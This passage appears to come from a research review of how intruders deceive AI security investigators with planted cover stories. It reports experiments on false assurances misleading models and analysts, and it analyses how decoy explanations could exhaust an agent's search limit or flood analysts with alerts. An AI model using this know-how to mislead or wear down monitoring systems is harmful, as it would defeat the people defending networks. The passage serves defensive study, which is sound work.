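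False assurances did more harm than false alarms because they gave the models a reason to stop looking. In a test of seven models, false assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws that four of them found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations in the study, and sometimes improved it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers and false assurances in 28 per cent. It seldom checked assurances unprompted, but when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances.

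A cover story is an assurance, so it benefits from this habit. Liu and Gao tried several ways to break it.

- Printing the cited line of code beside each note had no effect on false assurances, even though the line contradicted the note.
- Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the 83 functions that Liu and Gao used to choose the method. On 66 new functions the gain was about 8 points, which chance could explain.
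- Checking each claim in a separate call, then showing the model which claims the code contradicted, raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on new functions from 54 to 66 per cent. It caused no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and not statistically significant.

Showing the refuted claims also worked better than silently removing them. So labelling a claim with its source is probably not enough, and checking it needs to be a separate step. That step is harder with logs. Liu and Gao could check claims against the code, but an investigator checking a ticket number or a backup fault needs access to a ticket system or a schedule that the intruder can't edit.

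An investigator can also use a field that the intruder could have written. A record that someone gave "scheduled maintenance" as the reason for a command is reliable evidence that they gave that reason. It is weak evidence that maintenance was under way, but it gives the investigator a claim to check.

This approach should help against both kinds of deception, though nobody has tested it against ambiguity. If an intruder uses the same few fields to suggest five explanations, an investigator that gives those fields little weight weakens all five at once, without having to disprove each one. It would help less against an intruder who takes real actions to support the explanations, such as running a program under an employee's account, because the system itself writes the records of those actions.

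### How a verdict affects the person who checks it

Several of these defences rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how well people do this. Bono works at Microsoft, and the trial evaluated Microsoft's own agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Each of 167 professional analysts classified 25 emails, one group with the agent's verdicts and explanations and a control group without them.

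The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some. Each analyst who saw the agent's verdicts received one malicious email labelled "not malicious", with a plausible explanation taken from a harmless message. These analysts missed the malicious email 46 per cent of the time, while the control group, which judged such emails without a verdict, missed them 17 per cent of the time. The false verdict made a miss nearly three times as likely, even though the analysts could examine the message, its links and its attachments, and earned four times as many points for identifying a malicious email as for identifying a harmless one.

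The analysts had some reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95 per cent of the time, which was true of the emails they saw. Trusting it also made them better at recognising harmless emails. They got 86 per cent of these right, compared with 65 per cent in the control group. Part of the difference may come from the order of the emails, which was random for the control group. Analysts with the agent saw everything it called malicious first, so they had good reason to expect the rest to be harmless.

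False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Analysts with the agent wrongly accepted them 54 per cent of the time, while the control group misjudged the same kind of email 48 per cent of the time. Liu and Gao found a similar pattern in models, where false reassurances also did more damage than false alarms.

Analysts often do better with an automated investigator than without one. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025), analysts who used a product from Dropzone AI were 22 to 29 per cent more accurate and 45 to 61 per cent faster. But average accuracy is weak evidence of how analysts perform against deception, because an intruder whose cover story succeeds creates the situation in which Bono's analysts did worst.

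Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent classifies as harmless, since they mostly agree with it. That may be sensible when the agent's errors are rare accidents. But the analysts caught 54 per cent of the emails it had wrongly classified as harmless, and would have caught none if the agent had closed those emails automatically.

### Conflicts that experiments have measured

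The best-measured conflict is between catching more attacks and saving analysts' time. In Canale's complete system, the rules limiting what Gemini 4 could close stopped it from hiding four attacks from analysts, but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Spreading risk across connected accounts and machines defeated the cover stories, but analysts had to open an average of 4.3 case files for each detected attack, compared with 2.2 without it.

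Canale also compared automatic responses with human review. When the system acted on the model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median time of 8.9 minutes, and people reviewed six cases a day. When a person reviewed every alert, 32 attacks were contained, but the median time rose to 28.7 minutes and the number of reviews to 76 a day. Human review prevented more of the errors that misleading deception aims to cause, but it gave intruders about three times as long to work, and that delay is the aim of ambiguity-increasing deception. The intruders in this comparison didn't plant competing explanations. If they had, the human reviews would probably have been even slower.

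Liu and Gao measured a second conflict, between suspicion and the use of honest evidence, by removing every assurance from the notes. Removing false assurances did not help the models, but removing true ones lowered the share of flaws they found by 10 percentage points. Similarly, an investigator that ignored every innocent explanation in a log would probably raise more false alarms, because most of those explanations are true.

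### Conflicts inferred from how the defences work

An agent that has to look for alternative explanations is useful when the investigator has accepted a single false story, but it could be a liability when the intruder has planted many. Each planted explanation would give AIDA's Adversary a reasonable objection and a reason to ask for more records, and AIDA allows at most 15 searches. If each search has a 50 per cent chance of ruling out a false explanation, as in the earlier example, 15 searches would rule out five false explanations 94 per cent of the time, but ten only 15 per cent. An intruder who could increase the number of decoys from five to ten would therefore usually leave some standing when the searches ran out.

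The Judge must still decide, because AIDA has no verdict for an unresolved case. With ten explanations open, the Judge might have neither concrete evidence of an attack nor good grounds for dismissal. Tsegai and colleagues don't report how it behaves then.

Limits on searching have the opposite weakness. They stop an investigator from chasing decoys indefinitely, but also make the investigator less likely to find the record that would expose a single false story. Manivannan and Alharthi want to restrict how much of an account's history an agent can retrieve, and argue that this discards little when a case begins with strong evidence, such as someone opening a decoy file that no employee needs. An ordinary alert is weaker evidence, and the record that contradicts a cover story may be in another system, such as the company's backup schedule.

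The rule for unfinished cases can also favour either kind of intruder. Forcing a verdict helps a misleading intruder, who only has to keep the false story intact until the limit. Escalating the case removes that advantage but lets an intruder who creates ambiguity use up analysts' time. Canale's rule for risky alerts can be exploited in a similar way. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go to analysts without being filtered by the model, so an intruder could take up analysts' time by deliberately setting off many of them, though this would also draw attention to the accounts and machines involved.

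A company can reduce the conflict in alert triage by asking the investigator only whether to escalate. In the stolen-files case, the investigator doesn't need to know whether an outsider or the employee copied the files, because either is a reason to escalate. Planting evidence against the employee would then not help the intruder, and only harmless explanations could delay the decision. If the company also required support for dismissal from a source the intruder can't write to, adding more harmless explanations to the log would not be enough to close the alert.
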